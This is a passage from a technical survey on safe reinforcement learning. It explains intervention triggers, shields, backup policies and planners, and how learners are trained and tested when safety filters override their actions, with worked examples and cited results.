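A learner's uncertainty can also be high when little is at stake. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a score that rises in every unusual-looking scene may cause excessive intervention, and recommends comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports a false alarm in which one of its critics became too pessimistic just as its uncertainty spiked, and the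 safety layer corrected actions that needed no correction.

Designers can combine two signals to reduce one type of error, but usually at the expense of the other. Shithil and Liu intervene if either risk or uncertainty is high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) predicts failure only when a warning based on the robot's observations and another based on its actions agree. Suppose each of two signals catches 90% of dangerous states and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors:

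| Rule | Dangerous states caught | False alarms in harmless states |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | 99% | 19% |
| Both signals must agree | 81% | 1% |

The robot failure predictor sets its thresholds using only successful runs. This makes it possible to limit false alarms in similar runs, but not missed failures.

### Learning when intervention pays

A designer can set a penalty for intervening instead of a risk limit. In *DESTA* (2023), by Mguni, Islam and colleagues, a task agent pursues the reward while a safety agent tries to prevent harm. At each step both propose an action, and a third policy decides which one to carry out. The safety agent receives a penalty equal to the harm that occurs plus a fixed amount c for each intervention, so intervening is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than c.

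The penalty for intervening acts as an implicit risk threshold. In one task, each unit of harm carried a penalty of 100 points and each intervention a penalty of 5, so an intervention was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one unit of harm by more than five percentage points. In Frozen Lake, a grid world with dangerous cells, the penalties were 10 and 0.1, which lowered the threshold to one percentage point.

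In theory, the system can decide whether to intervene by comparing the expected costs of each choice. Mguni and colleagues found that training was unstable when the system learned these costs and the decision together, so they trained a separate policy to make the decision. In Frozen Lake, interventions clustered near the start, where random exploration could lead the agent into dangerous cells. The system had lower safety costs than the other methods in both Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task. But it can't be relied on early in training because it learns from the harm it is meant to prevent.

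In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) penalize planning time instead. Their controller chooses between a fast learner and a planner that looks a short, medium or long way ahead. Each action takes one unit of time, and computing each step of a plan takes another half unit. The inputs are the learner's uncertainty, the distance to the goal, the controller's previous choice and a short history of all three.

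The controller beat every fixed strategy in all five tasks. It took an average of 24.3 units in a box-pushing puzzle, against 44.7 for the best fixed strategy, and 12.2 against 30.0 with a robot arm. Removing the uncertainty input raised the average over all tasks from 24.1 to 36.8 units. Removing the history instead raised it to 43.5, so recent progress was at least as informative as uncertainty. In three tasks where the learner also trained on the planner's actions, the controller eventually stopped calling the planner.

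These results concern speed, like those for the kitchen robot's meta-controller. The box puzzle comes closest to a safety problem, since a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. When the penalty for planning increased, the controller used the learner more, sometimes even in unfamiliar tasks where the learner performed poorly. A safety agent with too high a penalty for planning would similarly allow avoidable harm.

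### Blending instead of switching

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no trigger. Their method, RL-AR, carries out a weighted average of two actions:

a = β(s) · a_safe + (1 − β(s)) · a_learner

The safe action comes from a controller that plans with an approximate model. The weight on this action, β(s), starts near 1 in every state and falls where the learner's actions are expected to give a higher return. If the safe action is 2 units of insulin and the learner's is 6, a weight of 0.9 gives 2.4 units and a weight of 0.25 gives 5.

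In four simulated tasks, including blood sugar control and a chemical reactor, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes. The same learning algorithm on its own averaged between 19 and 99 failures. The safe controller alone didn't fail either, but RL-AR later earned higher returns.

The method's early safety depends on the approximate model. Tian and colleagues varied two properties of a simulated patient and saw failures only when one was at most 3/8 of the model's value and the other at most 6/16. In the worst cases, all 100 episodes failed because the safe controller relied on the inaccurate model.

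Blending also assumes that any action between two good actions is also good. This is plausible for insulin doses, but if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their actions may send the vehicle into it.

### How misses add up

A trigger that misses 2% of safety-critical states sounds reliable. If an agent meets 20 such states in an episode and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

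1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one episode in three. The same calculation for other miss rates gives:

| Miss rate per critical state | Episodes with a miss, 5 critical states | Episodes with a miss, 20 critical states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 21% | 69% | 99% |

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports the last two rates, a 14% miss rate for its full collision predictor and 21% for a simpler version. These rates are for predicted collisions in a robot benchmark, so the episode figures only illustrate the scale of the problem. If each episode has 20 critical states, a trigger could miss only one state in 2,000 to keep misses to one episode in a hundred.

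A miss causes harm only if the learner chooses a harmful action, so the same trigger is safer with a better learner. If the learner chooses a harmful action in a tenth of the missed states, 4% of episodes contain a harmful miss instead of 33%.

However, misses are rarely independent. A trigger that fails in fog may fail at every crossing on a foggy day. With a 2% miss rate and 20 critical states per episode, there are 0.4 misses per episode on average, regardless of how they are distributed. If they all fell in the same episodes, the trigger would miss all 20 critical states in 2% of episodes and none in the others.

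## What the planner does when it takes over

When the trigger rejects the learner's action, another component chooses what the agent does instead. It can have the agent retreat under a backup policy, substitute the safe action closest to the learner's proposal, or plan a new route that is both safe and useful.

The car approaching the stationary lorry shows how much these choices differ. The car is 16 m from the lorry and travelling at 10 m/s, and the learned policy selects an acceleration of 2 m/s². The trigger rejects this action because the car could then no longer stop in time.

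| Replacement | What the car does for the next half-second | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Backup policy | Brakes at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s, 11.6 m from the lorry |
| Smallest change | Accelerates at 0.87 m/s² | 10.4 m/s, 10.9 m from the lorry |
| Planned route | Starts to move into an empty lane | Can pass the lorry without stopping |

The smallest change leaves no safety margin, because at 10.4 m/s the car needs all of the remaining 10.9 m to stop and has to brake fully from then on. Braking at once leaves 6 m to spare. Either way the car ends up behind the lorry, and only the planned route gets it past.

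### Switching to a backup policy

Bastani's method, *model predictive shielding*, switches between two policies. If π_L is the learner, π_B is the backup policy and f(s, a) is the state that the model predicts after action a, the agent carries out

a = π_L(s) if f(s, π_L(s)) is recoverable

a = π_B(s) otherwise

The backup policy can be very simple. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), the backup policy for a simulated pendulum pushes against the tilt in proportion to the angle, up to a fixed limit.

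Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. A recovery policy drives the robot towards a safe resting point, and an equilibrium policy keeps it there. The recovery policy can be a trained neural network, because the simulation checks at every step whether it would succeed. In the cart test, a version without the recovery policy was equally safe but covered the least distance, because the cart could not leave the small region where the equilibrium policy alone could hold the pole up.

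### Making the smallest change

A filter can instead search for the safe action nearest to the learner's proposal:

a = argmin ‖a′ − π_L(s)‖², over all actions a′ for which f(s, a′) is recoverable

The double bars denote the distance between two actions, and "argmin" is the action that makes this distance smallest. For the car, the result is the 0.87 m/s² in the table.

Many filters use a stricter condition, so that they start correcting earlier. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review one called a backup control barrier function. It simulates the backup policy and records the smallest safety margin h along the simulated path. The agent's next action may reduce this margin only at a limited rate:

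dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α limits how fast the margin h may shrink. With α(h) = h/2, a margin of 4 m may shrink by at most 2 m per second, and a margin of 1 m by at most 0.5 m per second, so the car would slow down gradually as it approached the lorry. The filter never carries out the backup policy and uses it only to measure the margin.

Smallest-change filters suit actions that vary by degrees, such as steering and braking. On the small grid, they have no smallest change to choose, because "up", "down" and "left" are all equally unlike "right". These filters also tend to correct the learner sooner than a switch does. Hamilton and colleagues found that switching worked better during training, and they attribute this to the fact that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the learner more room to explore.

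### Handing control back

In model predictive shielding, the takeover ends as soon as one of the learner's actions passes the test. Bastani gives the example of a running robot that slows down under the recovery policy and then resumes running without coming to a halt. This keeps takeovers short, but control can flip back and forth. Suppose the car's learner proposes to accelerate at every check:

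| Time | Speed | Gap to the lorry | Gap needed to accelerate | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 16 m | 17.35 m | Backup policy |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m/s | 11.6 m | 11.2 m | Learner |
| 1 s | 8.5 m/s | 7.6 m | 13.5 m | Backup policy |
| 1.5 s | 6 m/s | 4 m | 8.15 m | Backup policy |
| 2 s | 3.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 4 m | Backup policy |
| 2.5 s | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.15 m | Backup policy |
| 3 s | 0 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.35 m | Learner |

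Every decision in the table is safe, but the ride is jerky and the car creeps forward again after it has stopped. Engineers call this *chattering*, and it happens when the learner keeps heading for a boundary and the safety component keeps pushing the agent back. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) notes that even small rounding errors can push a simulated system back and forth across the switching boundary.

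Chattering can also undermine safety. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that a model of a machine may be inaccurate for rapid changes of command if nobody tested such changes when building the model. A filter that causes these changes can therefore push the machine outside the conditions under which the filter's safety guarantee holds.

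One remedy is a minimum length for each takeover, called a *dwell time*. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use it for a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. If the safe controller takes over at time t₀, the learner regains control only when its action is safe and

t ≥ t₀ + T_d

where T_d is the dwell time. With a dwell time of 2 seconds, the car would brake to a halt 6 m behind the lorry before the learner could act again. That removes the flipping on the approach, at the price of a longer takeover.

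A smallest-change filter can reduce chattering by taking its own future corrections into account. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues simulate the learner over the next M steps and choose the safe sequence of actions that minimises

w₀‖π_L(s₀) − a₀‖² + w₁‖π_L(s₁) − a₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π_L(s_{M−1}) − a_{M−1}‖²

The weights w set how much later corrections count. With M = 1, this is the ordinary filter, which may let a drone fly right up to a boundary and then correct it sharply. With a larger M, an early, gentle correction often makes the weighted total of corrections smaller. On a small real drone, M = 10 reduced the average size of the oscillations near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

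Another approach is to blend the two controllers' outputs instead of switching. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) recommends this for devices such as pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control. Blending carries the same risk here as in RL-AR, since the average of two safe actions can be unsafe.

### When the retreat itself gets in the way

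A backup policy can stop an agent from finishing its task even without chattering. Under model predictive shielding, the agent retreats whenever one more step would leave it unable to retreat, even if continuing would have been safe.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated hallway with a goal at the far end and a safe pocket in the side wall. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drives the robot into the pocket, or keeps it at the goal if it is already there. Under model predictive shielding, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. The same happened with the smallest-change filter.

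A third method, gatekeeper, differs from model predictive shielding in only one respect. Instead of testing a single moment for the switch to the backup policy, it looks for the latest safe one:

T* = the largest T between 0 and T_H for which "follow the task controller for time T, then the backup policy" is safe

The task controller keeps control of the robot if T* is greater than 0. In the hallway, T_H was 10 seconds, which allowed the search to find plans in which the robot could not get back to the pocket for a while but reached the goal before the obstacle arrived. With gatekeeper, the robot hid from the obstacle once and then went to the goal.

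| Method | Steps under the unchanged task controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |

Testing the possible switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 ms. The figures average only five trials. The tests used a simple hand-written task controller, so they measured the filters and not their effect on learning.

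A highway test had a similar result. The car's own lane was clear, the next lane had a moving vehicle, and the backup policy was to change to an empty lane further over. The other two methods triggered this lane change even though staying in lane was safe. With gatekeeper, the car stayed in its lane throughout. This advantage depends on a long enough search, because with a small T_H gatekeeper behaves almost exactly like model predictive shielding.

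### Planning a useful way out

gatekeeper still has only two policies to choose from. If the learner is heading straight for an obstacle and the backup policy is to stop, no switching time will take the agent round it. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a planner. At each time step, their system works as follows:

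1. The learner proposes an action.
2. If the predicted next state is recoverable under the backup policy, the agent carries the action out.
3. If not, the planner searches for the best sequence of actions over the next n steps, using only recoverable states.
4. The agent carries out the first action of that plan and starts again at step 1.
5. If the planner finds no plan, the agent follows the backup policy for this step.

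The planner looks for the sequence that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The first n terms are the rewards that the model predicts during the plan. The last term is the learner's Q-value, which estimates the reward after the plan ends. Without it, a five-step planner would have no information about a goal 20 steps away.

Suppose the robot on the small grid is in the cell left of the pit and the learner proposes "right". A two-step planner compares "up, right" with "up, left". Neither plan earns a reward, so the planner ranks them using the Q-values. The first plan ends above the pit, three moves from the goal, and scores 0.99² × 0.99² ≈ 0.96. The second ends five moves from the goal and scores 0.99² × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.94. The robot goes up and then right.

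If the Q-values were all 0, the two plans would tie. The planner would keep the robot out of the pit but would not favour moving it towards the goal. The quality of the takeover therefore depends on how much the learner has learned.

Robots with continuous movements have too many possible action sequences for a planner to try them all, so Banerjee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. In each round, it follows a branch that looks good or has had few visits. It samples ten new actions at the end of that branch and discards those that lead to unrecoverable states. It then scores the remaining actions with the learner's Q-values and uses the results to update the estimates further up the branch. After 100 rounds, it returns the best sequence found.

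Random sampling can miss a safe action, so the system needs step 5. Safety is guaranteed even if the planner doesn't find a good plan, because the agent still never leaves the recoverable states.

### Recovery regret

Banerjee and colleagues measure the cost of poor replacement actions with *recovery regret*:

RR = E[ I(s) · (V*(s) − Q*(s, π_R(s))) ]

Here π_R(s) is the replacement action, and I(s) is 1 if the learner's action triggers a takeover in state s and 0 otherwise. V*(s) is the best possible return from s. Q*(s, π_R(s)) is the return if the agent takes the replacement action once and acts perfectly afterwards. E averages over the states the agent visits, giving later visits less weight.

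Beside the pit, V* is about 0.961. The planned move "up" is the best move, so its regret is 0. If the backup policy instead chooses "down", the robot stays where it is, which wastes one move and lowers the value to 0.951, a regret of about 0.01.

If the learner keeps proposing "right", the robot will stand beside the pit for ever and lose the entire 0.961. Recovery regret can be small even when an agent never finishes its task, as it is here, because it is an average per step. Multiplying it by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example, gives the full loss.

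With the planner, the regret at a takeover has an upper limit:

V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ 2Bγⁿ + ε

B is the largest error in the learner's Q-values at the states where an n-step plan could end, and ε is how far the search falls short of the best plan. The model predicts the first n rewards exactly, so the planner's estimate of a plan's value can be wrong only in the final Q-value. That Q-value could be too high by B for the chosen plan and too low by B for the best plan, which explains the factor of 2.

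As the number of sampled futures grows without limit, ε falls to 0 and the recovery regret is of order γⁿ. This result needs several assumptions:

- The search must eventually find a plan if one exists, and its plans must approach the best one.
- The reward per step must have a limit.
- The states and actions must form a closed and bounded set (mathematicians call it compact).
- The learner's Q-values must vary continuously over that set.

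Two variants of the theorem use other assumptions. If the Q-values are within a fixed error e of the true ones everywhere, the regret is of order eγⁿ. If the set of states is unbounded, but the Q-values change at a bounded rate and each step covers a bounded distance, the regret is of order nγⁿ. The proof also requires the best possible route to stay within the recoverable states, because it compares the plan with that route. This condition fails if the car can pass the lorry only by swerving from a point where it can no longer brake in time.

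The bound shrinks exponentially with planning depth n, but slowly when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.99, γⁿ is 0.95 at a depth of five, 0.91 at a depth of nine, and 0.5 only at a depth of 69. At practical planning depths, better Q-values would tighten the bound far more than a deeper search.

### Results with fixed and moving obstacles

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with a planning depth of five and five training runs per task. Five tasks had a fixed environment. The other eight combined four courses with two types of robot. One type can accelerate in any direction (a "double integrator"), and the other has two separately driven wheels. One course had obstacles moving in small circles. The other three surrounded the goal with one rotating wall with a narrow gap, two such walls, or two thicker ones that left less time to get through.

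The comparison included plain model predictive shielding and three learners without a shield. One of these learners, TD3, received a penalty for every unsafe step. TD3 is a particularly useful comparison because the shielded learner uses a modified version of it. The table gives averages per episode after training. In the table, "planner" means the dynamic version of shielding and "backup" means the plain one.

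| Course and robot | Shield calls, planner | Shield calls, backup | Return, planner | Return, backup | Violations, TD3 | Return, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, any direction | 9.3 | 144.1 | 13.2 | −1.3 | 0.8 | −5.0 |
| One wall, any direction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Two walls, any direction | 4.5 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.3 | −3.6 |
| Two thick walls, any direction | 24.2 | 239.8 | 13.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −4.1 |
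| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 105.2 | 144.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | −5.3 |
| One wall, two wheels | 3.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| Two walls, two wheels | 5.5 | 52.5 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 3.0 | −3.4 |
| Two thick walls, two wheels | 18.4 | 106.2 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 | −3.6 |

Over these eight tasks, the planner version averaged about 21 shield calls per episode and the backup version about 90. These averages come from the paper's results table and match its reported 76% reduction, although the paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1. The reduction was smaller with moving obstacles and the two-wheeled robot, where calls fell only from 145 to 105 and the results varied a lot between training runs.

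The planner's effect on returns also depended on the task. The paper's headline gain is 29%, but a plain average of its published returns does not reproduce that figure, so the individual tasks are a better guide. Planning made almost no difference with a single wall. In double-gates+, which has two thick walls and a robot that can move in any direction, the return was 13.0 with the planner and −0.9 without it.

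The recorded paths explain the gap. When the learner tried to pass through the first opening, the plain shield pushed the robot back outside. As training went on, the learner explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so the shield blocked it more often. By the end of training, the shield was intervening in nearly half of the 500 steps allowed, and most runs never got past the first wall.

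The planner could take the robot through the opening, and the learner then trained on the successful moves. This worked poorly early in training. One robot got through both walls but then failed to head reliably for the goal, because the Q-values were still inaccurate. Later, better Q-values led to better plans, which gave the learner better examples.

TD3 had almost no violations in several tasks, but its return was negative in all eight. It had learned from the penalties to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles, and it lost a little reward for every step it waited. The other two unshielded learners, which limit violations in different ways, also had negative returns in all eight tasks, usually with more violations.

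The fixed environments were much easier. Neither shield had to step in after training, and the unshielded learners often did as well as the shielded ones. On a course with an obstacle directly in the way, two unshielded learners earned returns of 33.0 and 34.1 but averaged 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode. The shielded learners earned 20.2 with the planner and −1.8 with the backup policy. On a hill-climbing task, the backup policy did slightly better than the planner, with a return of 85.1 against 81.2.

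### What the planner needs

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the planning depth on the course with two thick walls. A depth of one gave much lower returns and more shield calls than a depth of five. A depth of nine led to good performance sooner than a depth of five, but both ended up at the same level. The number of search rounds needed grew roughly exponentially with depth.

Planning to a depth of five took about 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened. A simulator can pause during planning, but a real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 4 m in that time, so the recoverability check would have to allow for the delay. The code was unoptimised Python running on a single processor thread, and a faster implementation could reduce the time considerably.

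The need for a known, deterministic model is harder to remove. In the tests, the planner had the exact position of every wall and could predict where each opening would be five steps later. Other road users are less predictable. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half the cells in their small grids. A planner that had to avoid all of those cells would often find no route and stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends backup-policy shielding to models learned from data, but the designer must still supply the backup policy and the set of states where it is safe.

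## How the learner is trained when its actions are overridden

When an override replaces the learner's action, the designer must choose whether the training algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action or the executed one. This choice affects how well the learner performs with the override and whether it stays safe when the override is removed.

### Crediting the proposal or the replacement

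Suppose the robot on the small grid is in the cell left of the pit. The learner proposes "right", and a shield carries out "up" instead. Suppose also that every step costs 1, the state above is worth 5, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. All Q-values in the robot's cell start at 0. The step is then worth

−1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5

and Q-learning moves the entry for one action halfway from 0 to that number. The result depends on what the training record contains:

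| Training record | Q-value of "right" | Q-value of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.75 | 0 |
| Executed action | 0 | 1.75 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 10 added to the reward | −3.25 | 0 |
| Proposed action, with a reward of −10, recorded as a final step | −5 | 0 |
| Executed action, plus a separate final step for the proposal with a reward of −10 | −5 | 1.75 |

The simplest option is to credit the reward to the action the learner proposed, because the shield then needs no connection to the learning algorithm. But when the shield replaces "right" with "up", the value of "right" rises as if it were a good move. After many visits, both actions have a value of 3.5, so the learner doesn't prefer either. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it, a robot that breaks ties at random would step into the pit half the time.

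Crediting the executed action updates the value of "up" but not that of "right", which stays at 0. In this example, "up" still looks better. But if the state above were worth 0, the value of "up" would fall to −0.5, and "right" would look better for as long as the shield blocked it.

Penalizing the learner for proposing an overridden action gives it information about that action that it would otherwise lack. If the training record continues the episode after the proposal, the value of the state reached by the shield's replacement action offsets part of the penalty. Recording the proposal as the final step of the episode removes that offset.

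Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, but whether a learner can use that action depends on its training algorithm. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions that its current policy did not choose. It usually keeps a large store of old steps, called a replay buffer. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from actions that its current policy has just chosen, so a replacement action from the shield does not fit the assumptions of its update.

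### The best achievable return under a filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that constant correction need not lower the return a learner can eventually reach. They call the component that overrides unsafe actions a *safety filter*.

In the proof, an action is safe if it is sure to keep the agent in the winning region, the states from which it can stay safe for ever. A *perfect filter* φ then has two properties:

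- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the learner proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

The learner can treat such a filter as part of the world. If P gives the probability of each next state and r the reward, the filtered world has

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The best return in the filtered world equals the best safe return in the real one. It cannot be higher, because the filter lets only safe actions through, and the best safe policy still achieves it, because the filter never changes that policy's actions. So if a learner comes within ε of the best return in the filtered world, the learner and filter together come within ε of the best safe return in the real one.

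Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- every training episode starts in the winning region;
- the world and the rewards follow the same rules throughout, and the rewards have a limit;
- a perfect filter exists and does not change;
- the same filter stays in place after training.

The filter has to stay because of ties like the one beside the pit. A policy that always proposes "right" there is optimal with the filter on, but without the filter it sends the robot into the pit. Penalizing the policy for triggering the filter would break the tie. With a perfect filter, the penalty would not lower the best achievable return, since the best safe policy never triggers the filter.

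Real filters often reject some safe actions, and then the theorem does not apply. If the car's best route depends on a late swerve around the lorry, a filter that considers only braking lowers the best achievable return.

### Why learning speed is a separate question

The theorem concerns the policy that training eventually reaches. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind will converge on the filtered version. Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about shields whose corrections stay fixed. Neither result gives the number of steps needed to converge, and many neural-network learners have no guarantee of converging.

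A filter can speed up learning by preventing crashes that would have cut episodes short. It can also slow learning, because several proposed actions may lead to the same executed action and leave the learner with less varied experience. To reduce this problem, Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing a replacement close to the proposed action, or the learner's second choice if that is safe.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated a learned fallback policy to see whether the car could stop safely, and it allowed no violations in either of two tasks. The other used only a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. Final returns were at least as high with the filters as without them.

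How much the simulation-based filter sped up learning depended on the task. It helped a lot when the car was rewarded for driving fast around a circle close to the walls, which an unfiltered learner often hit. It made less difference when the car had to drive to a goal, often along a clear route. The filtered learner also finished with a higher return on the circle task. A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, so the gap is return that the other learners had not yet learned to earn.

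### Training through a learned filter

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to a filter that is itself a neural network. A safety critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action, assuming the agent then behaves as safely as possible:

Q_h(s, a) = max{ h(s), min Q_h(s′, a′) }

Here h(s) measures harm and is positive in unsafe states, and the minimum is over the next action a′. The filter network learns to produce an executed action a_exec that keeps the following sum small:

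‖a_exec − a‖² + λ · max{ 0, Q_h(s, a_exec) + δ }

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalizes actions that do not meet a safety margin δ, and its weight λ grows during training. If no action meets the margin, a large λ makes the filter favour the least harmful one.

The learner's objective contains only the task reward. It trains with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and credits the action it proposed with the results of the filtered action. To measure the value of this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues stopped training the learner through the filter, and separately trained a new learner through a finished, frozen filter.

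| Training | Return, object on a line | Safe episodes | Return, car on a circle | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Learner not trained through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| New learner, finished filter | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |

In the circle task, the return fell by more than half when the learner did not train through the filter. The result varied a lot between the three training runs, but the return fell in both tasks. A learner that has never trained with the filter's corrections keeps proposing actions that the filter must change, and it cannot plan for those changes. Safety also fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra unsafe proposals filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

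In another test of the method, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep out of areas reserved for people. While walking, it stayed out in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the return of an unfiltered policy. When something pushed the robot at the start, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 22% to 85%, but the return fell from 123 to 80. The robot often fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The theorem does not guarantee any of these results, because the filter is approximate and changes during training.

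### Testing learners with the override on and off

A learner shows *dependence* if it behaves safely only while the override is present. This can happen when it is trained with a permanent filter, and it becomes a problem if the override fails or someone removes it. Hamilton and colleagues measured dependence by testing every trained learner both with and without the override.

The experiments covered 880 learners in 88 setups, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Each of the four kinds of override either switched to a backup policy or made the smallest change that kept the action safe, and detected danger using either a predefined safe set or a simulation. The pendulum task used only the override that switched to a backup policy based on a simulation.

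Hamilton and colleagues compared PPO with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the learner for keeping its actions varied. They used five training configurations:

| Override during training | Action in the training record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No | Proposed | None |
| No | Proposed | For breaking a safety condition |
| Yes | Proposed | None |
| Yes | Proposed | For triggering the override |
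| Yes | Executed | None |

They left the pendulum out of the configuration that penalizes breaking a safety condition. They also describe a sixth configuration, left for future work, that would store the executed action and an estimate of what the unsafe proposed action would have done.

On the pendulum, the choice of algorithm mattered a lot when the record contained the executed action. SAC earned a return of about 985 out of 1,000 with or without the override. PPO earned 851 with the override but 307 without it, losing control of the pendulum after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. When PPO trained on its own proposed actions instead, it earned about 988 with or without the override.

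Training on the same kind of record also stopped PPO from learning to dock. Hamilton and colleagues think that repeated corrections near the safety boundary kept PPO from exploring enough. Another likely cause is that PPO's update is on-policy, but the corrected actions did not come from its policy. Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the executed action therefore suits some off-policy learners but can prevent an on-policy one from learning the task.

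In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and has to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. It also has to stay under a speed limit on the way, which is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m from the target. Speeding does not end the episode, so a spacecraft can break the limit many times and still dock successfully. The table gives the results for PPO on the two-dimensional version of the task, with the training record storing the action the learner proposed.

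| Override used in training | Penalty | Docked, override on | Docked, override off | Speeding steps per episode, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, safe set | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switch, safe set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switch, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switch, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Smallest change, safe set | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Smallest change, safe set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
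| Smallest change, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Smallest change, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Learners trained with the smallest-change overrides docked most often while the override was on, but their docking rate also fell the most when it was turned off. Docking rates alone can hide how much a learner depends on the override. The learners in the top row docked almost as often without it, but they broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of steps. Only learners trained with both a penalty and the switch that uses a predefined safe set were nearly safe on their own.

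The size of the penalties may explain why penalizing overrides worked so much better with that switch. Each override reduced the reward by 0.001 and speeding reduced it by at least 0.1, while docking added 1. With the simulated switch, penalized learners triggered the override about 108 times per episode, which reduced their reward by only 0.11 in total. The override kept them within the speed limit, so they had little incentive to slow down by themselves.

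With the predefined safe set, learners trained without a penalty had an average return of −22.5 even with the override on. Only speeding penalties could produce a score that low, so this override evidently did not always enforce the speed limit. Learners trained with a penalty would then have received the larger speeding penalty too. The override that was best for learning may therefore have been less safe during training.

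Penalties worked better in three dimensions. When tested without the override, penalized learners trained with either kind of switch docked in over 90% of episodes and broke the speed limit about once per episode. But penalized learners trained with the simulated smallest-change override never improved when tested without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether dependence develops. They did not test larger penalties.

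The most reliable configuration trained learners without an override and penalized them for breaking the safety condition. In two dimensions, these learners broke the speed limit about once per episode when they acted alone. Their average docking rate ranged from 68% to 93% across the four sets of runs, even though the override played no part in their training. Differences of 20 percentage points between overrides could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from 96% to 19% is much harder to explain that way.

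This configuration requires the learner to make its mistakes in training, which is acceptable only in a simulator or where mistakes do little harm. If training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using an override and penalizing the learner for triggering it.

They also report that PPO gained more from overrides than SAC and became dependent on them more often. The docking results are weak evidence for either claim. SAC rarely docked under any configuration, so its success rate had little room to fall, although its return fell from 0.4 to −47 in one penalized setup. The reward values had also been chosen for PPO.

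### Removing the override from training

In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses both a control command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals require less communication but leave less time to correct mistakes. If a short prediction shows the system tilting or moving too far, a backup controller takes over and updates at the shortest interval, and the learner loses 100 points.

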